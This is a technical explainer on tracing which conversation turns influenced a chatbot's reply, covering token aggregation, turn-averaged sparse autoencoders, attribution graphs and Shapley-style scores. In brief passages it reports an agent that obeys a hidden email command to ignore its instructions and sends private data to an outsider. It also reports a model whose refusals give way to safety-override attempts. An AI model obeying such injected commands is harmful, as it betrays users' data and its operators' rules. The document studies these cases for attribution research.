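The average of the K highest token scores is the maximum when K = 1 and the mean of all the scores when K equals the number of tokens. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses K = 5 for passages of text, and averages all the token scores if a passage has fewer than five tokens. *AttnTrace* reports that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. It suggests that the model gathers a sentence's information at these tokens and that the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise.

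In the dinner party example, the five highest scores in the early message are 0.02 and four scores of 0.001, so their mean is 0.0048. The latest message scores 0.015 and ranks first. The ranking already changes at K = 2, where the early message scores 0.0105. A top-K mean limits the effect of length, but it still misses an influence that comes from a single word.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much an ordinary mean can lose. They studied a related problem, tracing a model's answer to the documents in its training data. They trained a model on invented facts so they knew which documents contained each one. One test used 50 facts with 50 documents each, and an equal number of irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions. They ranked all the documents by score and counted how many of the 50 correct ones were in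 the top 50.

A simple gradient method found 1 per cent of the correct documents when it averaged the scores of all tokens, and 30 per cent when it averaged only the ten highest. The researchers also tried removing the factor 1 − p from the gradient for each token, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact well and gives its key word a probability of 0.99, this factor multiplies the word's score by 0.01. Without this factor, the mean over all tokens found 35 per cent of the correct documents, and the mean of the top ten found all of them.

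The improvement from selecting tokens therefore depended heavily on good token scores. It also varied between tasks. On a second task, the best number of tokens to keep, K, was larger. On an outside collection, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six percentage points in either direction. Yu and colleagues point out that K is one more setting to choose, and that real use provides no known correct answers to guide the choice. For a chatbot conversation, it would be sensible to rank the turns using several values of K and to distrust the ranking if the top turn changes.

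### Sentences or single words as scoring units

The method in *Tokengeist* combines two of the rules. Tang and colleagues add up the attention on all the tokens in a sentence. The score of a turn is then the highest score among its sentences:

score(turn) = maximum over sentences s in the turn of score(s)

Suppose the 200 tokens about the dinner party form ten sentences of 20 tokens each. Nine of the sentences score 0.02 each, and the one with "nuts" scores 0.039. The latest message is a single sentence that scores 0.15, so it ranks first. Adding sentences to a turn no longer raises its score by itself, but adding words to a sentence still does. If the early message were one unbroken list, as tool results sometimes are, it would count as one sentence, score 0.219 and rank first again.

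Tang and colleagues compared sentences with single words as the scoring unit. With words, a turn's score is that of its highest-scoring word, which is close to taking the maximum over its tokens. The comparison is therefore the most direct evidence on aggregation rules for conversations. It used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 20 tool-using conversations, 10 from ConFETTI (62 target spans) and 10 from TauBench (60 target spans). The researchers measured how well the links found between turns matched the annotated links (edge F1) and what share of the annotated original sources the method found (source recall).

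Sentences worked better for average attention. In the version that traces a reply back through several turns, they raised edge F1 by 16 points out of 100 on ConFETTI and by 13 on TauBench, and raised source recall on ConFETTI by 13. For AT2, which weights the attention heads by learned coefficients, sentences raised edge F1 by 11 points and source recall by 15 on ConFETTI, but the results on TauBench were mixed and the advantage was smaller.

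The researchers attribute this to attention spikes on punctuation, which they say a sentence score averages out. Their formula adds the weights rather than averaging them, but the effect is similar because a spike on one full stop matters less once the score includes the weights of twenty other words. When the units are single words, that full stop can determine the score of the whole turn.

AttnTrace did better with words than with sentences, especially on TauBench, where edge F1 rose by 7 points and source recall by 28. According to Tang and colleagues, smaller units give finer control over what each random sample contains. A word also rarely has more than five tokens, so averaging its top five token scores usually means averaging all of them. Tang and colleagues still chose sentences for all their experiments, because scoring words with AttnTrace requires far more runs of the model and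 becomes impractical for long conversations.

These differences are rough estimates, because they come from one model and about 60 targets per collection. They do show that the best unit depends on the method that produces the scores, so a rule that works well for average attention may not work for another method.

A score for a whole turn also doesn't show where in the turn the influence came from. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can select the right turn and still fail to locate the relevant words within it. They traced whole turns partly because smaller units would make the graph much messier and the scores harder to compare. When a turn takes the score of its highest-scoring sentence, software can at least display that sentence along with the turn.

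### Averaging the model's activations first

All the rules so far combine token scores after an attribution method has calculated them. Another approach is to average the model's activations over the turn and interpret the average. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer of a transformer. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, each activation has 3,584 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

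A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. Its encoder calculates a score for every feature, keeps the highest and sets the rest to zero. It is called "sparse" because only a few features are in use at a time. Its decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts to bring the output as close as possible to the original activation. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually show a language model the texts where it is most active and ask for a short description.

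An ordinary SAE works on one token at a time. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train one on whole turns. For a turn with n tokens and activations x₁ … xₙ, they calculate the average

x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ

and train the SAE to minimise

loss = ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

where enc and dec are the encoder and decoder. This is the standard training objective with a different input. The average has as many numbers as the activation of a single token, so the network and the training program can stay as they are.

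Averaging emphasises whatever is present throughout a turn. In an invented example, a turn has three tokens with the activations (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). The first number might represent the topic, which stays the same, and the second something about each word. The average is (1, 0), so the topic remains and the details of the words cancel out. Der and colleagues expect properties such as topic and style to survive averaging in this way. Much of what an ordinary SAE learns, by contrast, concerns single words or bits of grammar.

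The turn-averaged SAE was trained on about 1.58 million turns from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It has 32,768 features and uses 128 of them per turn. Its error is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, relative to the size of the original. On turn averages, its error was 0.097, against 0.355 for an ordinary SAE, so an ordinary SAE is a poor tool for interpreting an average. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 1.799, which is worse than the error of 1 that a network would get by always returning zero.

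A third design, the nested SAE, handles both. Its features form two halves, and its loss adds two errors:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − dec(enc(xₜ))‖² + ‖x̄ − dec₁(enc₁(x̄))‖²

The subscript 1 means that only the first half of the features is used. That half alone has to reconstruct the turn's average, while all the features together reconstruct the individual tokens. The nested SAE had an error of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, compared with 0.162 on tokens for the ordinary SAE. The researchers also trained two separate SAEs, one on the average and one on the difference between each token and the average. This two-SAE design has little use for attribution because changing a turn-level feature doesn't affect the token-level SAE's input.

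### What the averaged features describe

One turn wrongly stated, "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95" (the correct answer is 88). One of the turn-averaged SAE's strongest features for this turn was for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The ordinary SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the error. Der and colleagues found this example by browsing 316,000 turns for cases that illustrated the contrast, so it doesn't show how often the contrast occurs.

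Their larger tests used 2,000 turns not used in training. To get one list of features per turn from the ordinary and nested SAEs, they had to combine values from many tokens, and tried both the sum and the maximum. With the turn-averaged features, this gave five lists for each turn. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised every turn under 24 headings such as topic, tone and intent. The same model then compared two lists at a time against the summary and chose the list that described the turn more completely. The turn-averaged features won 87.9 per cent of these comparisons on average, and 79.7 per cent against the ordinary SAE with the maximum.

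In a different test, the judge received one list of features and ten texts, and had to pick the text that the list described, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. With the ordinary SAE, the judge was right 95.0 per cent of the time using the maximum and 87.0 per cent using the sum. With turn-averaged features, it was right 73.9 per cent of the time, because averaging removes most of the unusual words, which are the best clue to which text the list describes.

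These results have the same cause as the bias of the mean. In the 200-token message about the dinner party, the average would probably reflect the party planning and the friendly tone. Five words about nuts would barely change it, and a feature for food allergies might not be among the 128 in use. Turn-averaged features should therefore be more useful for explaining the manner of a reply than a detail in it. It is reasonable to look for a turn-level chattiness feature to explain a chatty tone that comes from the whole exchange, but token or sentence scores are better for explaining "made without nuts".

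Averaging also treats every token alike, which may be a mistake even for general properties. Der and colleagues mention earlier findings that models gather information about a sentence at its full stop and about a long name at its last token. A weighted average might keep more of the important information, but they leave this to future research.

The 87.9 per cent figure needs some caution because it depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the first words of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to fix its format, turn-averaged features won 49.1 per cent of comparisons, about what chance would give. They won between 62.7 and 83.1 per cent with Sonnet when no words were supplied, and with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without supplied words. The 83.1 per cent result comes from the same set-up as the main result, so the main result itself seems uncertain by several points.

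Turn-averaged features also ranked first on a measure that needed no judge, which scored how similar the feature descriptions were in meaning to the summaries. They scored 0.663, compared with 0.647 for the ordinary SAE with the sum and 0.617 with the maximum. The gaps are small, though, and language models had written both the descriptions and the summaries. None of these tests measured which description people found more helpful.

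### Attribution graphs with turns as units

A list of features describes a turn but doesn't show that the turn influenced the reply, so Der and colleagues use attribution graphs. Each node in the graph is an active feature or a possible output of the model, and each connection (edge) has a weight that estimates how much one node affects another. An ordinary graph has a separate node for each token at which a feature is active, while theirs has one node for each turn and layer in which the feature is active.

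The weight of the edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in a later layer, in the same turn or a later one, is

W(A → B) = (1/n) Σₜ a(A, t) · (d · gₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens in A's turn, a(A, t) is how active feature A is at token t, and d is the direction of feature A. The gradient gₜ measures how B's score, averaged over the tokens in B's turn, would change after a small change in the activation at token t. So d · gₜ is the effect on B's score of a small step in A's direction at that token. This is the same idea as gradient × input, applied to features instead of words.

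Suppose A's turn has two tokens, and d · gₜ is 0.3 at the first and 0.1 at the second. A turn-averaged feature has one activation for the whole turn. If that activation is 2, the weight is (2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. A feature from an ordinary SAE might have an activation of 4 at the first token and 0 at the second, which also averages 2, but its weight is (4 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.6. The ordinary feature gets a higher weight because it is active only at the token where B is more sensitive, whereas a turn-averaged feature doesn't record which tokens it was active at.

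Dividing by n makes the weight independent of the turn's length. This was deliberate, since averaged activations don't depend on length either. But the weights then reflect the mean over tokens, not the sum. If a feature has the same activation and the same effect per token in a turn of 10 tokens and a turn of 200, both edges get the same weight. Removing the feature from the long turn would change twenty times as many tokens and, to a first approximation, have twenty times the effect on B.

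The main benefit of using turns as units is a smaller graph. With 4 layers and 128 features, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens has 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 nodes if the units are turns and 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 if they are tokens. The reduction is greater in real conversations, which have longer turns. The TauBench conversations that Tang and colleagues used average about 27 turns and 7,082 tokens, which would give about 14,000 nodes for turns and 3.6 million for tokens.

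### A test with a system prompt

Der and colleagues tested whether the graphs could identify which part of a system prompt is relevant to a user's question. They had Claude write a prompt of twelve paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and treated every paragraph as a separate turn. Claude also wrote eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" was aimed at an instruction to show all the steps in mathematical problems. For each question, the researchers calculated the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution and compared it with that paragraph's share when the user made a neutral request.

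The share of the relevant paragraph rose for all eight questions and with all three kinds of SAE. It rose by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features and by 0.4 to 1.9 points with ordinary ones. In this test, the smaller graph did about as well as the larger one, but no better.

The increases were small compared with the differences between paragraphs. With turn-averaged features, the paragraph on mathematics received 6.2 per cent of the attribution for the neutral request and 7.0 per cent for the multiplication. An equal share among twelve paragraphs would be 8.3 per cent, so at least one other paragraph must have scored higher than the relevant one. The same is true for three more of the eight questions. The paragraph that gave the chatbot its name received 20.2 per cent even for the neutral request.

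Picking the paragraph with the highest score would therefore often be wrong. The useful signal was the change in score from the neutral request. This comparison could also help with length bias in token scores. If a long message gets a high sum for every reply, its sum for a neutral reply will also be high, and subtracting the neutral sum removes much of the effect.

### Do the graphs match the model's behaviour?

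To check the edge weights, the researchers added a fixed amount of feature A's direction to the activation at every token of A's turn and measured how feature B's score changed. They did this for the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, using 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and all three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. B's score almost always rose or fell as the edge predicted.

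The sizes of the edge weights and the effects matched less well. Edge weights ranked the effects most accurately for ordinary features, and had the strongest linear relationship with the effects for nested features. Agreement was clear but weaker for turn-averaged features. A perfect match was unlikely because the same amount was added for every feature, while an edge weight also depends on how active the feature was in the conversation. For all three kinds, agreement weakened as conversations got longer.

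The researchers also measured how much of the model's calculation the features together account for. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for the remainder. Completeness is the share of incoming edges that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The nested SAE scored highest at every conversation length, followed by ordinary features and then turn-averaged features. The order was the same for the share of paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. The nested design thus looks like the best choice for graphs, although its features usually came last when the judge assessed how well they described a turn.

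Edge weights have a more general weakness because they come from gradients. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, points out that a graph is calculated as if the same features stay active after a change. An SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features, so changing one feature can change which features the next layer keeps, and the graph does not account for this. Li set single features to zero in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The typical error in the predicted changes was 0.739 of the true change with an ordinary attribution graph and 0.121 when the calculation repeated the selection. On a grammar task, however, the corrected values predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the uncorrected ones. Li did not test turn-averaged SAEs, but they also keep only the highest-scoring features and could have the same problem.

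Der and colleagues tried their graphs on one 14-turn conversation in which a model at first refused the user's requests, later complied, and finally produced repetitive text with little meaning. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, still too many to read, so the researchers selected a small part by hand and grouped similar features. In the resulting graph, the repetitive text traces back to a feature for attempts to override a chatbot's safety rules, and that feature traces back to the subjects of earlier turns. When the researchers used ordinary features, they found none for such attempts, and the strongest edges led to features with no sensible connection to the repetition.

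This is a plausible account of how a whole conversation can shape a reply, and a list of highlighted tokens could hardly have provided it. But it is based on a single conversation, and the researchers chose by hand which nodes to keep. Their interventions covered conversations of up to six turns, and agreement was weaker in the longer ones. One could check the account directly by changing an earlier turn and seeing whether the model still ends in repetition.

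## How can one tell whether the latest message, an earlier turn or the whole conversation is responsible?

Removing whole turns requires no rule for combining token scores, but someone has to choose which turns to remove together, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same reply. The dessert conversation is short enough to try every combination.

The target span is again "made without nuts", which follows two messages about the allergy (turns A and B) and a request for a dessert (turn C). Suppose we measure the span's log-probability for every combination of the three turns, leaving the chatbot's replies in place, and define the gain as the increase over its value when all three turns are missing. In this invented example, the replies have no effect, and the gain is 0 for every combination without turn C, because nobody has asked for anything to eat. The gain is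 1 for turn C alone and 4 for turn C with A, B or both. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1 makes the span 2.7 times as probable, and a gain of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable.

### The latest message alone

The simplest test compares the full conversation with the latest message alone. The gain is 4 with the full conversation and 1 with the latest message, so the span is about twenty times as probable with the history as without it. Turn C explains why the chatbot proposed a dessert, but most of the reason for leaving out nuts comes from earlier turns. If the two gains had been nearly equal, the latest message would have been enough. This may be common, since *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often did about as well in real conversations with a reduced history as with the full one.

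The opposite comparison keeps the history and deletes turn C, and the gain is then 0. Turns A and B have no effect on this span without the dessert request, so the reply needed both the request and the history.

Neither comparison distinguishes turn A from turn B, because both treat the history as a single block. Whoever runs them also has to decide what belongs to that block. If the system prompt tells the chatbot to name allergens, an operator who wants to know whether this instruction mattered should remove it with the history, while a user interested in the effect of the earlier messages should leave it in place.

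### Which words depend on the history?

One can also make the same comparison separately for each token, which helps when a reply is long and it is unclear which words to choose as the target span. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe, which first finds the output tokens that depend on context and then looks for their sources.

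As in the Tokyo example, the model evaluates its recorded words with and without the context. Suppose the chatbot's reply begins "Here is one made without nuts", and the first three words are equally probable with and without the history. The invented probabilities for the other three are:

| Word | Probability with full history | Probability with turn C alone | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
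| made | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| without | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| nuts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The three logarithms add up to 3, the difference for the whole span, and "without" contributes most of it. In their main tests, Sarti and colleagues selected tokens that scored more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average. In this example, only "without" meets this threshold.

PECoRe can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next words and not just for the word it chose:

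D = Σ over words y of p(y | with context) · log [p(y | with context) / p(y | without context)]

This measure detected context-dependent words at least as well as the simple ratio. A gradient-based measure, the share of total input importance that falls on the context, did poorly. Heavy use of the context overall is therefore not a reliable sign that a particular word depends on it.

PECoRe finds the sources by taking the gradient of the difference between the model's predictions with and without the context. This builds on Yin and Neubig's contrastive method without requiring anyone to pick an alternative word such as "with" or "gluten". For the dessert reply, it would score the tokens of turns A and B for their contribution to the change at "without".

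Sarti and colleagues tested this on translation from English to French, with models they had trained to use up to four preceding sentences. French has two words for "they", so the right choice can depend on an earlier sentence. On 250 examples from subtitles, one model chose the right pronoun in 83 per cent, but in only 58 per cent was it right with the earlier sentences and wrong without them. In the remaining 25 per cent, it would have been right anyway, for instance because it tends to choose the masculine. Attributing one of those pronouns to an earlier sentence would mean crediting a sentence that supports the word but wasn't needed to produce it.

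PECoRe can also find unexpected dependencies. In a passage about rugby, a model translated the score "26-00" as "26:00", but it wrote just "26" when it translated without the context. PECoRe traced the colon to "10:00", the time of day in the previous sentence.

These results are encouraging, but they come from translation with a few sentences of context, and a long chat would probably be harder. Sources were harder to identify when the models used earlier translated sentences as well as earlier English ones. Accuracy also fell when PECoRe had to find the context-dependent words itself rather than starting from words that people had marked.

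### Removing one turn at a time

Leave-one-out works for whole turns as it does for sentences. Removing turn A leaves turns B and C, which still give a gain of 4, so turn A scores 4 − 4 = 0. Turn B also scores 0, and turn C scores 4 − 0 = 4. Taken at face value, these scores attribute the whole effect to the latest message, even though the comparison with turn C alone showed that the history makes the span twenty times as probable.

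The zeros are correct, but they mean only that removing any one of those messages by itself would not have changed the reply. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to scores of this kind, shows that leave-one-out can give every unit a zero even when the outcome depends on the units. That would happen here if the user had asked for the dessert twice.

Removing turns A and B together has an effect of 4 − 1 = 3. A large effect for the pair and none for either turn alone typically indicates that the two turns repeat the same information. This pair is easy to find because both turns mention nuts, but a conversation of 20 turns has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Starting with turns that are similar in meaning is sensible, though it can miss turns that convey the same restriction in different words.

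Trinh and colleagues measured a similar gap with Llama 3 8B on questions that came with a text. When they kept only the passage that TokenShapley ranked highest, the model retained 46 per cent of the accuracy it had gained from the full text. It lost only 6 per cent of that gain when they removed just that passage. Their explanation for such gaps is that the other passages supply the same information.

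Group removal works in the dessert conversation because the chatbot's replies in between don't mention nuts. If one of them had contained "I'll avoid nuts", the restriction would have remained in the transcript after both user turns were removed. Tang and colleagues trace such chains from turn to turn, but none of the tests described here does.

### Adding the turns in the order they occurred

Prefix gain starts from an empty conversation and adds the turns one by one. Each turn's score is the rise in the target's log-probability when the transcript grows to include it:

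gᵢ = log P(y | turns 1 to i) − log P(y | turns 1 to i − 1)

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed this score, called temporal gain, in *The Why Behind the Action*. They use it to explain the actions of agents, which are models that work through a task with tools and stored memories. They score each step in the agent's record, such as a user message, a tool result or a retrieved memory.

In the dessert conversation, turns A and B each add 0 and turn C adds 4. Leave-one-out gives the same numbers, but for a different reason. Here, nobody has asked for a dessert when turns A and B arrive, so neither can make the span more probable yet. Turn C therefore gets credit for its own effect and for everything the earlier turns contribute to the reply.

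Prefix gain would give different scores if the user had asked for the dessert first and then sent the two messages about nuts before the chatbot answered. The request would get 1, "I am allergic to nuts" would get 3, and "remember, no nuts" would get 0. Leave-one-out would still give 4, 0 and 0. Prefix gain is therefore good at locating new information that arrives after a request, but poor at crediting a standing instruction or preference, which users usually give before the request it applies to.

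Qian and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to generate and score eight agent trajectories. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The step with the highest gain was a user message reporting that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. In another, an agent read an email containing a hidden command to ignore its instructions, then sent private data to an outsider. The tool result with the email had the highest gain. When an agent answered two questions about a document, the user's request had the highest gain, and the tool result with the document's text also scored high.

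These attributions make sense, but the researchers designed the scenarios and judged the selected steps by reading them. Their numerical test measures only how well sentences are chosen within a step that prefix gain has already selected, not how often prefix gain selects the right step. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. Their method's top-ranked sentence was among them in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for leave-one-out and ContextCite.

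Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat more direct evidence from dialogue in *Tell Me Why*. They built a chatbot that discusses pupils' behaviour problems with teachers and recommends what to do. For each recommendation, their program selects the turn with the highest prefix gain and then scores the teacher's sentences within it. The top sentence matched the judgement of two experts in 77.8 per cent of cases, compared with 73.6 per cent when the program scored all the teacher's sentences in the dialogue without first selecting a turn.

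That improvement is modest, and the experts marked sentences that support a recommendation, which are not necessarily the ones that influenced the model. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that selecting only the top turn may miss evidence spread over several turns. In the dessert conversation, their procedure would select turn C and then search it for a sentence about nuts.

### Testing what a unit can do alone

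For the sentence scores, both groups of researchers add two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in log-probability when a sentence is missing, so it measures whether the sentence is necessary. "Hold" is the log-probability with that sentence alone minus the log-probability with the full text, so it measures whether the sentence is sufficient. The value for the full text cancels out, which leaves

drop + hold = log P(y | the sentence alone) − log P(y | everything except the sentence)

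The same calculation is useful for turns if the request, turn C, stays in place. Turn A with only turn C gives a gain of 4, and everything except turn A also gives 4, so turn A scores 4 − 4 = 0. Turn B also scores 0. An irrelevant turn, such as "my sister is visiting", gives a gain of 1 with only turn C, while everything except that turn gives 4, so it scores −3. Leave-one-out gives all three turns zero, so it can't distinguish a repeated restriction from an irrelevant remark.

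### Averaging over all orders

Prefix gain depends on the order in which the turns occurred. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging a turn's gain over every order in which the turns could be added to the calculation. Whatever the order, the turns included at each step keep their original positions in the transcript.

| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
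| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The top row shows the prefix gain. Turn A gets credit only in the order C, A, B, where it is the first to add the restriction after the request. It therefore scores 3/6 = 0.5, and so does turn B. The three values add up to 4, the total gain. Leave-one-out scores also add up to 4 here, but only by coincidence.

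Unlike leave-one-out and prefix gain, Shapley values thus give the history some credit. They have rarely been used to explain conversations at the level of turns. *SAVOIR* (2026) calculates them for the utterances of a dialogue, but uses them to distribute rewards when training a model.

The Banzhaf value is similar but gives every combination of the other turns equal weight. Turn A adds 3 when turn C is present and turn B is absent, and 0 in the other three combinations, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4 = 0.75. Turn B gets the same, and turn C gets (1 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.25. These values add up to 4.75, more than the total gain of 4, so they are not shares of it. ContextCite's straight-line fit gives the same weights if it covers all the combinations equally and omits the penalty, and its scores are not percentages of the effect either.

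### The choice of unit changes the credit

Suppose we treat turns A and B as one unit, "the history", because both concern the allergy. Only two orders remain. If the history comes first, it adds 0 and turn C adds 4. If turn C comes first, it adds 1 and the history adds 3. The Shapley values are 1.5 for the history and 2.5 for turn C.

When the two turns were separate units, their values added up to only 1, although the conversation and the model were the same. The history is credited with 3 points only in orders where turn C comes before all the mentions of nuts. With two separate mentions, this happens in a third of the orders, so the history's value is 3 × 1/3 = 1. When the mentions are merged into a single unit, it happens in half of the orders, so the value is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

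More generally, if n turns each state the restriction and any one of them is enough, their Shapley values add up to 3/(n + 1). If a user mentions the allergy nine times, those nine turns get a total of 0.3, or about 0.03 each, and turn C gets 3.7. Few people would expect repeating an instruction to make it count for less.

Adding up the Shapley values of small units, as Xiao and colleagues do for the tokens of a sentence, therefore doesn't generally give the Shapley value of the larger unit. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores calculated for different divisions into units are not directly comparable, because each division allows different combinations. Holding part of the conversation fixed has the same effect. If turn C always stays in place, only turns A and B share the remaining gain of 3, and each gets 1.5. A program that displays "turn A: 0.5" or "turn A: 1.5" should state which units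 it used and what it held fixed.

### The Owen value

The Owen value solves the problem of inconsistent totals by grouping the units in advance. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which members of the same group appear consecutively. With turns A and B in one group and turn C in another, this excludes the orders A, C, B and B, C, A. Averaging over the remaining four orders gives 3/4 = 0.75 each for turns A and B and 10/4 = 2.5 for turn C.

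The scores for turns A and B now add up to 1.5, the same as when the two were merged into one unit. Software could show a user that the messages about the allergy contributed 1.5 and let the user open that entry to see 0.75 for each message. Mentioning the allergy more often no longer shifts credit to the request, because nine mentions in one group would still total 1.5.

The same method can connect scores for tokens with scores for turns. In the earlier example with two sufficient tokens in turn A and one in turn B, ordinary Shapley values gave each token 1/3, so turn A received twice as much as turn B. If each turn is a group, the Owen values are 1/4 for each token in turn A and 1/2 for the token in turn B, so both turns receive 1/2. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses this kind of hierarchy to explain text that a model generates from long documents.

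A drawback of the Owen value is that three equally effective tokens no longer receive equal credit. Naudot and colleagues list this failure of symmetry as one of its properties. The scores can also depend on how the tokens are grouped. Grouping them by turn is uncontroversial, but someone has to judge which turns concern the same subject.

### Degree of responsibility

Shapley and Owen values divide up an amount. A different approach begins with a yes-or-no outcome and measures how close each unit came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined the degree of responsibility of a cause as

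1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Something that isn't a cause gets 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a later review, dates the definition to 2004. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. After a victory by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

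For the dessert reply, let the outcome be that the span stays likely, meaning a gain of at least 3. Removing turn C alone prevents this, so turn C has a degree of 1. Turn A becomes decisive only after we remove turn B, so k is 1 and turn A's degree is 1/2. Turn B also has a degree of 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 rather than 1 because they aren't shares of a total. If the user had mentioned the allergy nine times, each mention would have a degree of 1/9, while turn C would stay at 1.

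The result depends on the threshold between likely and unlikely. If a gain of 1 were enough, turn C alone would suffice, and turns A and B would have a degree of zero. Probabilities have no natural threshold, so the measure is better suited to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an agent issued a refund.

Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case that matters for repeated messages. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy zero, because his throw was only a backup.

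Turns A and B could be related in the same way. The model might take the restriction from turn B, which is closer to the request, and use turn A only if turn B is missing. Removing text would then give the same numbers as if the model had used both turns. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to look inside the model while it processes the full conversation, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what the model is using.

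The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives that were open to a person, so it doesn't measure moral responsibility.

### What removal does to the rest of the transcript

Most of these calculations use log-probabilities for conversations that never took place, so unnatural text can distort the scores. If we delete turn A, the word "remember" in turn B refers to something no longer in the conversation. Pronouns can also lose their meaning, since "She can't eat them either" makes sense only after a message that mentions a person and a food.

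Deleting a user message together with the chatbot's answer avoids leaving two assistant turns in a row, but the score then measures the effect of both rather than of the user's message alone.

These artefacts affect the tests to different degrees. Leave-one-out makes one gap at a time. Shapley values require many combinations of turns, and in a long conversation most of them have several gaps. Prefix gain uses only real beginnings of the conversation, which are coherent. But when a beginning ends with an assistant turn, the target reply follows another reply, so it is better to add each assistant turn together with the user message after it.

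Masking hides part of a transcript without removing it. TextGenSHAP replaces the hidden tokens with a filler, so all other tokens keep their original positions. However, a row of filler tokens may be as unusual an input for a chatbot as a gap. AT2 blocks attention to the hidden tokens instead. In a conversation, this block has to apply to all later tokens, not only to those in the reply. Otherwise, information about turn A could still reach the reply through the model's internal values for a later turn B, which were calculated with attention to turn A.

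Another remedy is to replace a turn with a neutral one from the same speaker. Turn A could become "my sister is visiting", which preserves the alternation of roles and reads like an ordinary message. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) applies a related idea to the chatbot's turns with a procedure called Turn Surgery, which modifies one assistant turn at a time and replays the recorded user messages to find out which turns affected the model's later behaviour. A replacement has content of its own, so the score measures the difference between the original message and its replacement. Averaging over several replacements makes the score depend less on any one of them.

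Replacing a message instead of deleting it matters most for the latest message. Almost any reply becomes improbable if we delete the message it answers, so we may learn little about the effect of turn C's particular wording from its leave-one-out score of 4. Suppose we replace the request for a dessert with a request for a main course, and the gain over deleting the message is still 3.8. Then 3.8 of turn C's score comes from asking for food of some kind, and 0.2 comes from asking for a dessert in particular.

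It also helps to measure the effect of removing a turn that can't have mattered. If deleting the message about the sister's visit lowers the reply's log-probability by 0.4, a drop of 0.5 from deleting another turn is weak evidence that the other turn influenced the reply.

### When the whole conversation is the right answer

Sometimes no single turn is responsible for a span of the reply, even with perfect measurements. The simplest case is repeated information. If the user mentioned an allergy in two turns, one can still name both and say that either was enough. If the user mentioned it in most of their messages, picking one is arbitrary, and it is more accurate to attribute the span to a restriction that runs through the conversation.

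Turns can also matter only in combination. Suppose the user writes "my sister is coming on Friday" in one message and "my sister can't eat nuts" in another, and later asks for a dessert for Friday. Let the gain be 4 with the request and both messages, and 1 with the request and at most one of them. Removing either message lowers the gain by 3, and so does removing both. The two leave-one-out scores therefore add up to 6, twice the effect of the pair. Presenting either message alone as the source would be misleading, because neither raises the gain without the other.

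Comparing the sum of the leave-one-out scores with the score for removing the whole group is a useful check for any group of turns. If the sum is smaller, some of the turns probably duplicate each other. If it is larger, some probably depend on each other. If the two match, the effects may be separate, although duplication and dependence within the group could also cancel out.

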